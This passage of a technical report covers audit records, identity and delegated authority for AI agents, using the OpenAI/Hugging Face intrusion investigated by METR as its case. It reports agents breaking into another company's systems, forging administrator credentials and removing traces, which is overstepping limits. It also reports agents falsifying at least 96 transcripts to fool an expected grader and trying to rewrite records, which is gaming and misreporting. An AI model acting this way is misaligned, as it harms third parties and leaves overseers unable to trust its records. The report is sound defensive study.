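The copy of the later board has a different weakness, because agents could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. By OpenAI's timeline, agents had forged administrator credentials for the package store on 13 July, and on 19 July they regained administrator access and created an administrator account. METR considers tampering unlikely, since every deletion attempt it saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try. But it had no transcripts from the agents that broke into OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July, and it does not rule tampering out.

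The transcripts could in principle reveal messages deleted from the board, because the tool call that posted each message would remain. In practice, comparing the two is too noisy, because a deleted message would look much like a failed post. METR extracted about 110,000 apparent messages from the transcripts, far more than the board contained, and attributes the excess mainly to failed posts and partly to duplicates.

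Three people could not read transcripts of this length in six days, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed no deliberate deception but is not confident that it would have detected any.

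### Falsified entries in the transcripts

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified records of tool calls, in which the recorded result was not what the recorded command had produced. According to their reasoning, the agents did this because they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and reject solutions obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such grader.

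All the falsifications that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, and the transcripts showed the agents preparing them. METR searched for subtler or more extensive cases and found none. However, a better forgery would be harder to find, and the search missed at least one instance that the investigators knew about from elsewhere, so the figure of 96 is a minimum. Many agents also aimed to rewrite older entries. METR saw none succeed by 13 July, but it cannot rule out that some did, particularly after agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems.

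OpenAI's report seems to contradict the main finding. It states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Yet METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied, which METR took to be the authoritative version. Both statements could be true if graders and monitors read a separate log. OpenAI may also mean only that no agent changed an entry after the system had written it, which would agree with METR. Or there may have been no graders or monitors to mislead, if no grader was reading ExploitGym transcripts and OpenAI's present system for monitoring models' reasoning did not yet cover these runs. OpenAI does not specify which logs it means, and METR, which had not seen the report before publication, did not check the claim.

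### What Hugging Face's logs could confirm

Hugging Face had its own records, which OpenAI did not control. On 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's longer *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, described the two ways the intruder got in and how it moved through the company's systems, and gave examples of the commands.

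Neither company could identify the attacker from its own records alone. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its response to the breach. Credentials are long random strings, so the match was very unlikely to be a coincidence. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account.

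The two sets of records also agree on when the attack ended. Hugging Face reports cutting off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents finding that day that their credentials no longer worked. An agent that invented its whole transcript could not have produced this match. But Hugging Face's logs show what reached its servers, and cannot by themselves show which of 700 agents sent a request, which model was running, or how the agent reasoned.

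OpenAI reports that agents gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines, which would usually have let them alter any logs stored there. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a September 2026 investigation by outside researchers, reports that agents tried to remove traces of their work. The researchers used only public information, including traces the agents had left online, and still found many kinds of behaviour that earlier accounts had not described.

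### Signatures among the agents

The only digitally signed records METR describes came from the agents. On 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name. Another agent noted in its reasoning that the board had no authentication, so anyone could use any name. Within hours, agents were publishing public keys and signing messages, especially instructions to proceed or stop. METR counted 19 keys and 429 signed messages by the end of the day. Those signed messages were less than 1% of the roughly 63,000 text messages on the board that week.

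Each agent announced its own key and nobody vouched for it, so a valid signature did not show who the signer was. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The secret keys must also have been open to copying, like any key an agent can read. The signatures would not have protected the board as evidence either, because someone with administrator rights could have deleted a signed message without leaving a gap, or replaced a public key and signed new messages that would verify against it.

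The agents' scheme addressed impersonation but made the completeness and timing of the record no more certain. It is not evidence that the agents kept better records than OpenAI did.

### Which gaps signed external records would have closed

OpenAI's transcripts were ordinary logs, not a tamper-evident audit trail. By a long-established standard, the component that controls and records a program's actions should be out of the program's reach, impossible to bypass, and small enough to check thoroughly. The transcripts were not out of the agents' reach, since agents could influence what went into them, and METR had no way to establish whether the logging was impossible to bypass.

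The transcripts are strong evidence for the course of the attack, because forging the main events would have required consistent changes to hundreds of transcripts, the message board and Hugging Face's logs. They are much weaker evidence for any single tool call, and a dispute over one payment would depend on a single call.

If a separate recorder had signed and timestamped each action as it happened, and immediately sent a copy or a fingerprint to an outside party, the gaps would have changed as follows.

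| Gap in the evidence | Effect of signed external records |
|---|---|
| No times for single actions | Closed |
| Stretches lost in resets | Closed for everything already sent out |
| OpenAI's word that it removed nothing | Later removals would show, but not actions that nobody recorded |
| Board copied after agents had administrator rights | Changes made after the outside party received its copy would show |
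| Falsified tool results | Closed only if the recorder observed the real action from outside the agents' reach |
| Messages on channels that nobody logged | Still open |
| Mistakes by the models that analysed the transcripts | Still open |

The falsified results are the hardest case because they were false before they entered the transcript. Signing the transcript afterwards would have certified a false record, and linking its entries with hashes would only have preserved that record.

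People might also have failed to act on better records. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

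## Choosing what to prove and where to record it

Before a company installs logging software, it has to decide which claims it may need to prove and who might want to falsify the evidence. Even a perfect list of tool calls would not show which model requested them or who had authorised the spending, so "record everything the agent does" is too vague a goal. Ordinary logs are enough if an agent works only on its owner's systems and no outsider will ever have to believe the records. The purchasing agent is a harder case because four companies may blame one another for its mistakes.

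### Seven claims

The dispute over the 48,000 euros involves seven claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In the payment dispute | Evidence that can support it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model ran | The provider used the version named in the contract | Statistical tests of outputs, remote attestation (signed evidence from hardware about the software running on it), or a mathematical proof of the computation | Whether the model received honest input |
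| Which agent acted | The order came from the company's agent and not from a copy | A credential tied to a secret key that only the agent's software can use | Whether someone stole the key |
| Whose authority | The company let the agent spend 48,000 euros | A signed, limited delegation from the company | Whether the payment was what the company wanted |
| Which input and output | This text went in and this request came out | Hashes of both, held by the vendor and the provider | Whether the text was true |
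| Which action took effect | The bank sent the money to this account | The bank's own record | Why the agent asked for it |
| When | The order came before the company withdrew the agent's authority | A timestamp from an outside service | How long before the timestamp the event took place |
| Nothing is missing | The agent made no other payments that day | A recorder that the agent cannot bypass, planted tests, and comparison with the bank's records | Actions through channels that nobody thought of |

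The claim about time needs evidence of both the earliest and the latest time the record could have been completed. Suppose the company withdrew the agent's authority at 10:00, and the vendor says the order went out at 9:58. An outside timestamp of 9:58 shows that the record existed by then, so the vendor cannot have written it at 10:05, but it doesn't show how much earlier the vendor wrote it. If the record also contains a random number that the bank first issued at 9:57, it must have been completed between 9:57 and 9:58.

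### Who might cheat

A log is weak evidence against anyone who could have written or changed it. The company therefore has to consider each party separately.

An outsider might alter an invoice or steal a key. The agent might produce false records, as OpenAI's agents did in at least 96 transcripts, so the company should discount anything the agent's commands can overwrite. The vendor, as operator, can edit every file on its servers and sign the new version with any key it holds. The provider can substitute a cheaper model, and it may hold the only records of tools that run on its servers. The company and the bank also have motives to lie, since the company could deny raising the agent's spending limit and the bank could deny receiving a warning.

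For each claim, the company should ask who would gain by falsifying it, and then obtain at least one record that this party could not write or delete. The vendor would gain from a transcript that blames the model, so the company needs the provider's copy of the output. The provider would gain from hiding that it substituted another model, so its statement about which model ran is not enough.

If the vendor and the provider collude on a false story, their records will match, and only the company and the bank can contradict them. Counting records is also misleading when one firm keeps several, so Hugging Face's logs were more useful to investigators than another OpenAI log would have been.

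### Where to put the recorder

The standard that OpenAI's transcripts failed to meet comes from the reference monitor, an idea that dates from a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource, such as a file, and it must be impossible to bypass, safe from tampering and small enough to check. A recorder needs the same properties. If an agent can bypass it, entries will be missing, and if someone can tamper with it, entries may be false. Nobody can be confident that the recorder prevents either problem if it is too large to check.

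The easiest place to put a recorder is inside the agent's program. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that a programmer can add with one line of Python. The package records tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. It has about 5,300 lines and needs no other packages to run, so a careful reviewer could read all of it. But it runs in the same program as the agent. If the agent can execute commands on that machine, it might start a second program that contacts the bank directly, and the log would show the command but none of the second program's requests. This kind of recorder is useful for finding honest mistakes but much less useful against a misbehaving agent or a dishonest vendor.

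A recorder that runs in the harness, outside the sealed environment where the agent's commands run, is harder for the agent to reach. It can store the model's complete input and raw output before anything else processes them. Only the provider is as well placed to do this. But the vendor still controls the harness and can change the recorder or its files.

A tool gateway is a separate server that passes on every tool call. The harness sends the payment request to the gateway, which adds the bank credentials, records the request and forwards it to the bank. If only the gateway has the credentials and the network blocks all other routes to the bank, the agent cannot pay anyone without leaving a record. The company can run the gateway itself so that the vendor doesn't control it. Of the four places, the gateway comes closest to a reference monitor. However, it doesn't receive the invoice or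 the model's full input. It also delays every call slightly, and it is an attractive target because it stores so many credentials.

The service that receives the request can also record it. Neither the agent nor the vendor can alter the bank's log, which contains the order as it arrived. The log doesn't include the agent's reasons for sending the order, and it covers only orders sent to that bank. The company also depends on the bank to keep good records and share them.

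Placing recorders at several points can show where an error entered. Suppose the supplier's real account number ends in 4471, but the money went to one ending in 9026. The records would differ as follows under three explanations.

| Record | Fraudster altered the invoice | Model output the wrong account | Harness swapped the number and an employee later edited the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice at the company's mail server | 9026 | 4471 | 4471 |
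| Model's output at the provider | 9026 | 9026 | 4471 |
| Request at the gateway | 9026 | 9026 | 9026 |
| Order at the bank | 9026 | 9026 | 9026 |
| Vendor's transcript | 9026 | 9026 | 9026 |

The vendor's transcript and the bank's record are the same in all three cases. The mail server and the provider, which have no part in making the payment, hold the records that distinguish the cases. The pattern in the middle column could still have several causes, such as hidden instructions in an attachment or a rule that was lost when the harness summarised the conversation. An investigator would need the model's full input to tell these causes apart.

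If the gateway writes an entry only after the bank replies, a crash between sending the order and writing the entry can leave a payment with no record. Writing one entry before sending the order and another after the reply is safer, because a crash then leaves the first entry without a second, and the company knows to check with the bank. The company must also decide what happens when the recorder breaks down. It can stop all payments until someone repairs the recorder, or let them continue unrecorded, which will benefit an attacker who can crash the recorder.

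### An architecture for linked records

Kühlewind and Birkholz combine several of these placements in their proposal (last revised 7 September 2026). In one of their examples, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Each company may have a log of its own part, but unless the logs are linked, the traveller can't establish which of the three agents went wrong or who owes a refund.

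The design has three acting roles: the user, the agent, and the tool or service that the agent calls. Each records its own part in the interaction. An audit store keeps the records, an attestation service supplies evidence about the software that made them, and a transparency log, which only allows additions, issues receipts showing that it contains a record. An auditor then compares what happened with what the user asked for and authorised. One company can fill several roles, though this reduces the number of independent witnesses.

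The proposal defines four types of record. In the payment example they would contain the following:

- An interaction record holds the company's instruction to pay the invoice, the model's replies and any approval by a person.
- A delegation record shows the agent passing on part of its authority, for instance by letting a subagent read invoices but not pay them.
- An authorization transition record shows a change in what the agent may do, such as a manager raising its limit from 10,000 to 50,000 euros.
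- An action record describes the payment order at the point where it took effect.

All four records share an identifier that travels with the requests from company to company, and each record also points to an earlier event. An auditor can therefore trace the order back to the instruction behind it. The auditor can also use the transition records to work out the agent's authority at any moment. If the limit rose to 50,000 euros at 9:00 and fell back to 10,000 at noon, a payment of 48,000 euros at 9:40 was within it. If the noon record is missing, the auditor will wrongly conclude that a similar payment at 14:00 was authorised.

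Attestation and transparency logs protect these records in different ways. Attestation ties a record to the software that produced it and to that software's configuration, with evidence that can range from the producer's own signature to a report from secure hardware. Once a transparency log has issued a receipt for a record, nobody can plausibly deny that the record existed at that time with that content. A record with excellent attestation can still disappear if no outsider has a copy, and a record can already be false when it enters a transparency log. Even a record with both protections may accurately preserve an order that was based on a forged invoice.

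The proposal is unclear about who creates action records, which would matter in court. Its overview assigns them to the agent, but its definition places them at the boundary where the action took effect, and according to another passage, an independent auditing service signs them. The vendor can falsify a record that its own agent writes, but would need help to falsify one written by the bank or an independent gateway. A company that buys a product based on this design should ask who writes the action records.

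Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems that their design does not solve: services that refuse to keep honest records, collusion among all the parties, and the alignment of the model, meaning whether its behaviour matches what people want. An agent can do something harmful with valid authority and leave flawless records of it. The design is also meant for investigations after the event, so it would not have stopped the payment.

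The architecture is an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months unless renewed, and has no formal endorsement from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (May 2026) asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on common record formats and shared identifiers. Other engineers raised objections in the mailing-list discussion *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. Thomas Fossati found "quite a lot of overlap" with existing groups. Kieran Sweeney, of the firm cred.ninja, wanted guidance for chains of agents in which some services rely on cookies or simple access keys instead of OAuth, the common standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account. One such service in the middle of a chain could break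 the link between the user's instruction and the final action.

The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, according to the request's public history, which gives no reason. The topic still got a "birds of a feather" session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November. Wood's *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* describes such sessions as a first community-wide discussion of a subject that may be ready for new work. The agenda set aside half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, and excluded presentations of particular solutions. It ended with questions for the participants but does not include their answers, and it remains unclear whether a working group will follow.

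Linked records also reduce privacy. After the November meeting, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gave the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition and leaves time for a job interview the current employer doesn't know about. Anyone who could connect the agent's requests to different services would learn far more than from a list of airline websites. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service and putting only hashes in the transparency log. However, a hash still reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time, and separate identifiers make it harder for an honest auditor to connect the records.

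### Two simpler receipt formats

Other proposals leave out the architecture and specify only what one record should contain. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) cites seven other drafts with related formats. Its own format, from August, is among the simplest. Each receipt records the action, its details, whether it succeeded and when, and includes a signature and the signer's public key. An older draft, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), requires eleven fields, including the version of the agent's software, the session and a "trust level" from 0 to 4. In both formats, every record after the first includes a hash of the one before it, so later changes break the chain.

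The two differ on who signs. In the deployments Sahu has in mind, a separate control component running beside the agent signs. Sharif makes the signature optional and uses the agent's own key for it. Sahu's arrangement protects better against the agent, provided the agent can't reach the key. Neither protects much against the vendor, which presumably runs the control component as well. Sahu warns that anyone who obtains the key, or can run code with the signer's permissions, can fabricate a whole history that passes every check.

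The two formats also record the details of an action differently. Sharif's stores only a hash of the data sent to a tool. Sahu's can store the details themselves, but Sahu recommends hashes for sensitive content because auditors may keep and share receipts for years. An auditor cannot read the account number from a hash, but one who has the exact text of the request can hash it and check for a match. The auditor can also hash one version with the account number ending in 4471 and another with it ending in 9026, and see which matches. An outsider who can guess the rest of the request can test account numbers in the same way, so a plain hash gives limited secrecy for short, predictable data such as payments.

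Several fields are less informative than their names suggest. Sharif's optional field for the model's name contains whatever the record's writer entered, so it doesn't prove which model ran. In Sahu's format, "success" would be true for the misdirected payment, because the bank carried out the order. Sahu also says that the time in a receipt is only the signer's clock reading.

If someone removes the last 50 receipts from a log in Sahu's format, the remaining chain is still consistent. Sahu acknowledges this and says that detecting the removal requires information held outside the log. Sharif's format ends each session with a closing record, so a shortened session would look unfinished, although a crash could have the same effect. However, each session starts a new chain with no link to the previous session, so deleting a whole session would leave the other chains intact.

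Commercial software for Macs already uses Sahu's format, and four programs can check its receipts. For a company choosing between such products, the exact format probably matters less than who has the signing key and whether an outsider regularly receives the latest hash.

### Finding out whether anything is missing

No format for individual records can show that a log is complete. Sahu writes that a valid chain supports the claim that nobody has altered the log since it was written, but not the claim that it shows everything the agent did. An action can be missing because it bypassed the recorder, the recorder failed to log it, or someone later removed the entry.

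Later removal is the easiest of these to detect. According to Zorz, the vendor could delete an embarrassing day's records from a Halo-record log and recompute the hashes, and the file would still look consistent. A witness outside the vendor's control can reveal the deletion if it periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the witness stored a count of 4,210 records at noon on Monday and the vendor later presents a log with only 4,180 up to that time, the vendor has removed records. The witness can't detect records that were both written and removed between two of its checks, or actions that were never recorded.

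To prevent unrecorded actions, the company has to find every route by which the agent can affect the outside world. For payments, it can keep the bank credentials only in the gateway. But if the agent can also send email, it could persuade an employee in the accounts department to make the payment by hand. OpenAI's agents found an unexpected route of this kind in the package store. A company can therefore be confident about a route it has closed, but much less confident that it has found every route.

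It can also test the recorder by planting actions. For example, an auditor sends invoices from an invented supplier whose bank account the company controls, keeps a private list of them, and later checks whether each resulting payment appears in the log. One missing payment proves that the log is incomplete.

Suppose a fraction *b* of all actions bypasses the recorder, and each planted action independently has the same chance of doing so. The probability that *n* planted actions reveal the problem is:

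1 − (1 − b)^n

If 1% of actions bypass the recorder, the chance that 300 planted actions all appear in the log is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so the test has about a 95% chance of revealing the problem. For a bypass rate of *b*, roughly 3/*b* planted actions give the same chance. A rate of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 planted actions, and 300 would reveal the problem only about 26% of the time. At that rate, a company whose agent makes 50,000 payments a year would have about 50 unrecorded payments.

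A recorder that misses 1% of actions would log all 300 planted payments only about one time in twenty. Finding all 300 in the log does not mean there is a 95% probability that the log is complete.

The calculation fails if the planted actions are unlike the ones that go missing. Suppose payments over 40,000 euros make up 2% of the total, and a fault keeps half of them out of the log, so the overall bypass rate is 1%. If the planted payments have the same mix of sizes as the real ones, each has a 1% chance of going missing, and the calculation holds. But if the auditor saves effort by planting 300 payments of one euro, all of them will appear in the log and the fault will remain hidden. An auditor who suspected a problem with large payments could plant ten of them and have a 99.9% chance of finding this fault.

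It also fails if the tests are not independent. A recorder that is out of service for seven hours in every 700 misses 1% of a steady stream of payments. If the auditor plants all 300 payments within the same minute, they will probably all be recorded or all be missed, and the chance of finding the problem is about 1%. Spreading the payments at random over several weeks avoids this.

Deliberate cheating is harder to catch. A dishonest vendor that can recognise the test supplier will make sure to record payments to it. The model may also recognise a test, as the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 showed, and behave differently. Planted invoices therefore need realistic amounts, histories and correspondence, and the vendor should not know when they will arrive. Even then, a random test with 300 payments has only about a 0.6% chance of detecting a thief's plan to hide a single transfer among 50,000.

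Comparing the log with the service's records avoids this weakness, because it covers every payment rather than a sample. The gateway gives each order a unique reference, which the bank includes in its own records. At the end of the month, the company matches the two lists. Suppose the gateway's log contains 1,204 payments, the bank's statement contains 1,206, and 1,203 appear in both. The totals differ by two, but four payments are unmatched. The one that appears only in the gateway's log may be an order that the bank rejected. The three that appear only in the bank's statement are more serious, because either the recorder missed them or someone paid by another route.

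The company should compare all payments from its account, including those made with other credentials, or it will miss an agent that has found another way into the account. It should compare amounts and account numbers as well as references, since a recorder could log the right reference with the wrong details. Software has to do most of the comparing. Kuan told Zorz that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion carried out roughly 17,600 actions, which would take a person about twelve days without a break to read at one a minute.

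Like METR's check of OpenAI's transcripts against the message board, this comparison needs a separate record. Many actions leave no such record. A bank keeps a list of payments, but if the purchasing agent copies a few figures from a confidential price list into an email to a supplier, the mail server's log will show only an ordinary message.

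## Giving an agent an identity and tying it to someone's authority

The gateway's log may list "purchasing agent" as the source of the 48,000-euro order, but any program that could reach the gateway might have used that name. The company and the bank need evidence that links the order to one running program, and that program to somebody's permission to spend the money. Banks have long asked people for an identity document and a signed authority to use the account, and engineers are now adapting the digital equivalents for agents.

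### What can have an identity

It is often unclear what "agent" refers to. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that AI agents have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. A "single" agent is often a group of instances running on several models. In the payment example, an identity could belong to any of the following.

| Identity of | In the payment example | Who can vouch for it | What it leaves open |
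|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The version named in the contract | The provider | Which agent used the model |
| The software | The vendor's purchasing program, version 3.2 | The vendor | Which running copy acted |
| The running instance | The copy started at 9:00 for this company | Whoever runs the machine | Whether anyone had authorised it |
| The principal | The company | The bank, which checked the company's papers when it opened the account | Whether the company wanted this payment |

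Existing standards do not always distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. Flanagan reports that engineers at the IETF's November meeting discussed how loosely OAuth's "client identifiers" make this distinction.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance, defined as one context window and its initial user, or roughly one chat session. Instances of the same model can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as documentation of the model, past incidents, and the instance that started this one. An aircraft's tail number similarly leads to that plane's maintenance history. If the purchasing agent starts a sub-agent that misbehaves, an investigator could follow the link back to the original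 session.

Someone could deceive the bank by altering an agent's ID in transit, forging one in the vendor's name, or attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypting the connection prevents alteration, and the vendor's signature on the ID lets the bank detect a forgery. Copying a genuine ID is harder to prevent because an ID is only data, so the program presenting it must also give new proof each time that it has a secret key.

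### Issuing a short-lived credential

Many agents have no identity of their own. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, so a service cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. Other agents use API keys, long random strings that work like passwords for software. Anyone who copies an API key can use it, and they often appear unprotected in configuration files and logs.

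One alternative is SPIFFE, a standard for giving identities to workloads, which are running programs. NIST is considering it for agents, together with SPIRE, software that implements it. The vendor could use them as follows:

1. The vendor registers a name, such as spiffe://vendor.example/purchasing-agent, and the conditions that a program must meet to receive it. For example, the program must run under a certain user account from an approved software package.
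2. When the harness starts, it asks a SPIRE component on the same machine for an identity. The component asks the operating system which program is calling, and compares the answer with the conditions.
3. If they match, the component creates a pair of keys. A SPIRE server signs a certificate that links the name to the public key for a short time, commonly an hour. The secret key stays on the machine and never enters the model's context window.
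4. The harness connects to the payment gateway, presents the certificate, and uses the secret key to sign data that is new for this connection.
5. The gateway checks the server's signature on the certificate, the expiry time, and the harness's signature. Because the data is new, a recording of an earlier connection would fail the check.
6. Before the hour is over, SPIRE issues a new certificate.

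A thief who copies the certificate and key at a random moment can use them for half an hour on average. An API key that the vendor replaces once a year would give the thief about six months. But the short lifetime helps little if the thief still controls the machine, because SPIRE will keep issuing new certificates to any program that meets the conditions.

Many services accept a token instead of a certificate. A token is a short piece of data, usually signed by the server that issued it, that lists what its holder may do. An ordinary "bearer" token works for anyone who presents it. With an extension called DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession), the token contains the fingerprint of a public key, and the sender signs the address and time of every request with the matching secret key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. NIST recommends such measures, and the guidelines it finalised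 in September (NIST, 2026) cover token protection more generally.

SPIFFE names work best among systems that already trust the same issuer. An IETF working group, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), is developing standards for programs that operate across several systems. The vendor and the bank would need such standards if the harness contacted the bank directly.

### Signing requests to websites

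An agent browsing the public web visits many sites that have no arrangement with its vendor, and websites often block automated visitors. *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a Google engineer's presentation at an IETF meeting, describes agents as "guilty by association". It argues that sites want customers who come through agents, so both sides would gain from a reliable way to recognise agents.

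HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing selected parts of a web request, offers a way to give an agent an identity that websites can check. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a known address on its website. The agent's software signs each request and includes a pointer to that address, and the website it visits fetches the keys and checks the signature. *From detection to trust*, published by Castle, a company that sells bot detection, reports that OpenAI is adopting the method for its agents.

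Such a signature covers only the parts of the request that the signer selected. Signing the site's address and the time is enough to identify a visitor. This signature shows that the request came from OpenAI's service, but not which user sent the agent. Someone who could change the body of the request could also alter a payment amount without invalidating the signature. For a payment, the signature should also cover a hash of the order.

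### Acting on someone's behalf

A gateway that has identified the purchasing agent must still determine what the agent is allowed to do. On the web, people usually grant such permission through OAuth. A user logs in to an authorisation server and approves a request, the server issues a token with limited permissions, and a program presents the token to a service. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that this design assumes a person is there to consent and one program contacts one service. A purchasing agent may work overnight and pass tasks to other agents. If it reuses an employee's token, the bank's log will show its actions as the employee's.

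An OAuth extension called token exchange identifies the employee and the agent separately. The agent sends the authorisation server its own credential and the employee's token, and receives a new token with separate fields for the person ("sub", for subject) and the agent ("act", for actor). If the agent passes the task on, a further exchange can put the sub-agent in the "act" field and move the purchasing agent to a second "act" field nested inside it. Under the standard, the nested field is only informative, and services should base their decisions on the current actor.

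South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build a fuller system from OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login protocol. The system uses three tokens: one for the user's identity, one for the agent's identity and properties, and a signed delegation token that links the two and states the agent's permissions. A service can then check that it is dealing with an AI agent, who the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do.

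The agent's token can also describe what the agent cannot do. In an example from South and colleagues, a physician's agent can read only text but logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's whole file, including a specialist's video assessment, and the agent recommends a diagnosis without using the video. If the credentials had described the limitation, the portal could have asked for human review.

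South and colleagues also want to translate permissions written in ordinary language into precise access rules. This could be the hardest step for the purchasing agent. The company may want the agent to pay "routine invoices", but software can only enforce a rule about amounts, dates and accounts, so somebody has to decide whether 48,000 euros is routine.

### Passing on less authority than one has

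Suppose the company signs a delegation that lets the purchasing agent pay suppliers in the company's register until 18:00, up to 50,000 euros per payment. The delegation contains the agent's public key. At 9:00 the purchasing agent gives a sub-agent the office-supply invoices for one hour, with a limit of 5,000 euros per payment. The harness writes this second delegation, puts the sub-agent's public key in it, and signs it with the purchasing agent's secret key.

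Each delegation should convey no more authority than the one before it. If *A*₀ is the set of payments that the company itself may order, *A*₁ the set it allows the purchasing agent, and *A*₂ the set that the purchasing agent allows the sub-agent, then:

A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

The sub-agent presents both delegations with every order. The gateway or the bank would treat its orders as follows.

| Order from the sub-agent | Result | Reason |
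|---|---|---|
| 4,800 euros to a registered supplier at 9:20 | Accepted | Within both delegations |
| 7,200 euros to the same supplier at 9:25 | Refused | Over 5,000 euros, although the purchasing agent could have ordered it |
| 4,800 euros to an unregistered account at 9:30 | Refused | The company's restriction to its register still applies |
| 48,000 euros at 9:40, with a new delegation in which the sub-agent raises its own limit to 60,000 | Refused | The new delegation exceeds the one before it |
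| 4,800 euros to a registered supplier at 10:30 | Refused | The sub-agent's hour has ended |

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposed extension, makes this narrowing mandatory at every step and requires services to check the whole chain. It also recommends time limits and lets services set a maximum chain length.

The lower limit is useful only if the sub-agent can't get the purchasing agent's key. If one harness runs both agents and any command can read the harness's files, a hijacked sub-agent could sign as the purchasing agent and spend up to 50,000 euros at a time. The vendor controls both keys, so the lower limit does not restrict the vendor.

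Narrowing each delegation also doesn't limit the total. In its hour, the sub-agent could make eleven payments of 4,800 euros, or 52,800 euros, without breaking any rule. Similarly, if the purchasing agent has a budget of 50,000 euros a day and gives 5,000 to each of 20 sub-agents, every delegation is narrower than the company's, but together the sub-agents can spend 100,000. Somebody has to keep a running total, and the gateway can do this if every payment goes through it. If the company has accounts at two banks that each check the delegations separately, neither bank will know what the other has paid. The company could then split the budget in advance, for example into 30,000 euros at one bank and 20,000 at the other.

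The restriction to the supplier register would have stopped the misdirected payment, provided the gateway or the bank had a copy of the register and compared account numbers. A 50,000-euro limit would not have stopped it, because the payment was for 48,000 euros. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token contain restrictions like these instead of a broad permission such as "make payments".

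### How the bank checks another company's chain

Within one company, a central server can keep track of every delegation. The bank has no access to such a server at the vendor or the company. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a draft written for the WIMSE group, argues that no widely deployed system lets a service check a chain from another organisation by itself while also supporting withdrawal of authority and a joint audit afterwards. The draft lists ten requirements for such a system but does not propose one. To meet them, the bank would check that:

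1. The first public key in the chain belongs to the company.
2. Every signature is valid, from the company's delegation to the sub-agent's.
3. No delegation has expired or exceeds the one before it, and nobody along the way has replaced the company with a different principal.
4. The sub-agent has signed this particular order with its own key, so a thief who copied the chain cannot use it.
5. The agent's authority covers the order, and the company has the right to draw on the account. Without the second check, someone could trick an agent with permission to make payments into paying from another customer's account.
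6. The bank's list of withdrawn delegations is recent, and none of these delegations is on it.

The first check of a company's key cannot be fully automated. A bank can download a key presented as the company's, but a person or institution has to establish that it is. The bank can do this when the company opens its account. A website that receives an agent from an unfamiliar company has to rely on someone else's word or take a risk. Reece notes that this check is needed only once per organisation, because the old key can sign its replacement.

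Reece wants services to make these checks without contacting the company each time. Contacting it would slow every payment and make the bank dependent on the company's servers. In other settings, it would also reveal to an organisation where its agents were active. Without that contact, though, there is a delay before the bank learns that the company has withdrawn its permission. Suppose the bank updates its list every 15 minutes, most recently at 9:55. If the company withdraws the agent's authority at 10:00, an order at 10:09 will still go through. The bank could update the list more often, or contact the company before making large payments. If an attacker blocks the updates, the bank should refuse orders once the list is older than the bank's set limit.

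The company may also want a manager to approve payments above a certain amount. Under Reece's requirements, the delegation would contain this condition, and no sub-agent could remove it. The approval would cover the exact amount and account, and would work only once so that it couldn't pay the same invoice twice. The manager must also see the actual order they are signing. If the screen shows the account ending in 4471 but the order contains the one ending in 9026, the approval will look valid but authorise the wrong payment.

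Frequent requests make approvals less reliable. NIST compares the problem to an attack in which people are sent repeated login prompts until they press "approve". If the purchasing agent makes 200 payments a day and 2% of them exceed 40,000 euros, a manager who approves only those can realistically compare all four with their invoices.

### Signed payment mandates

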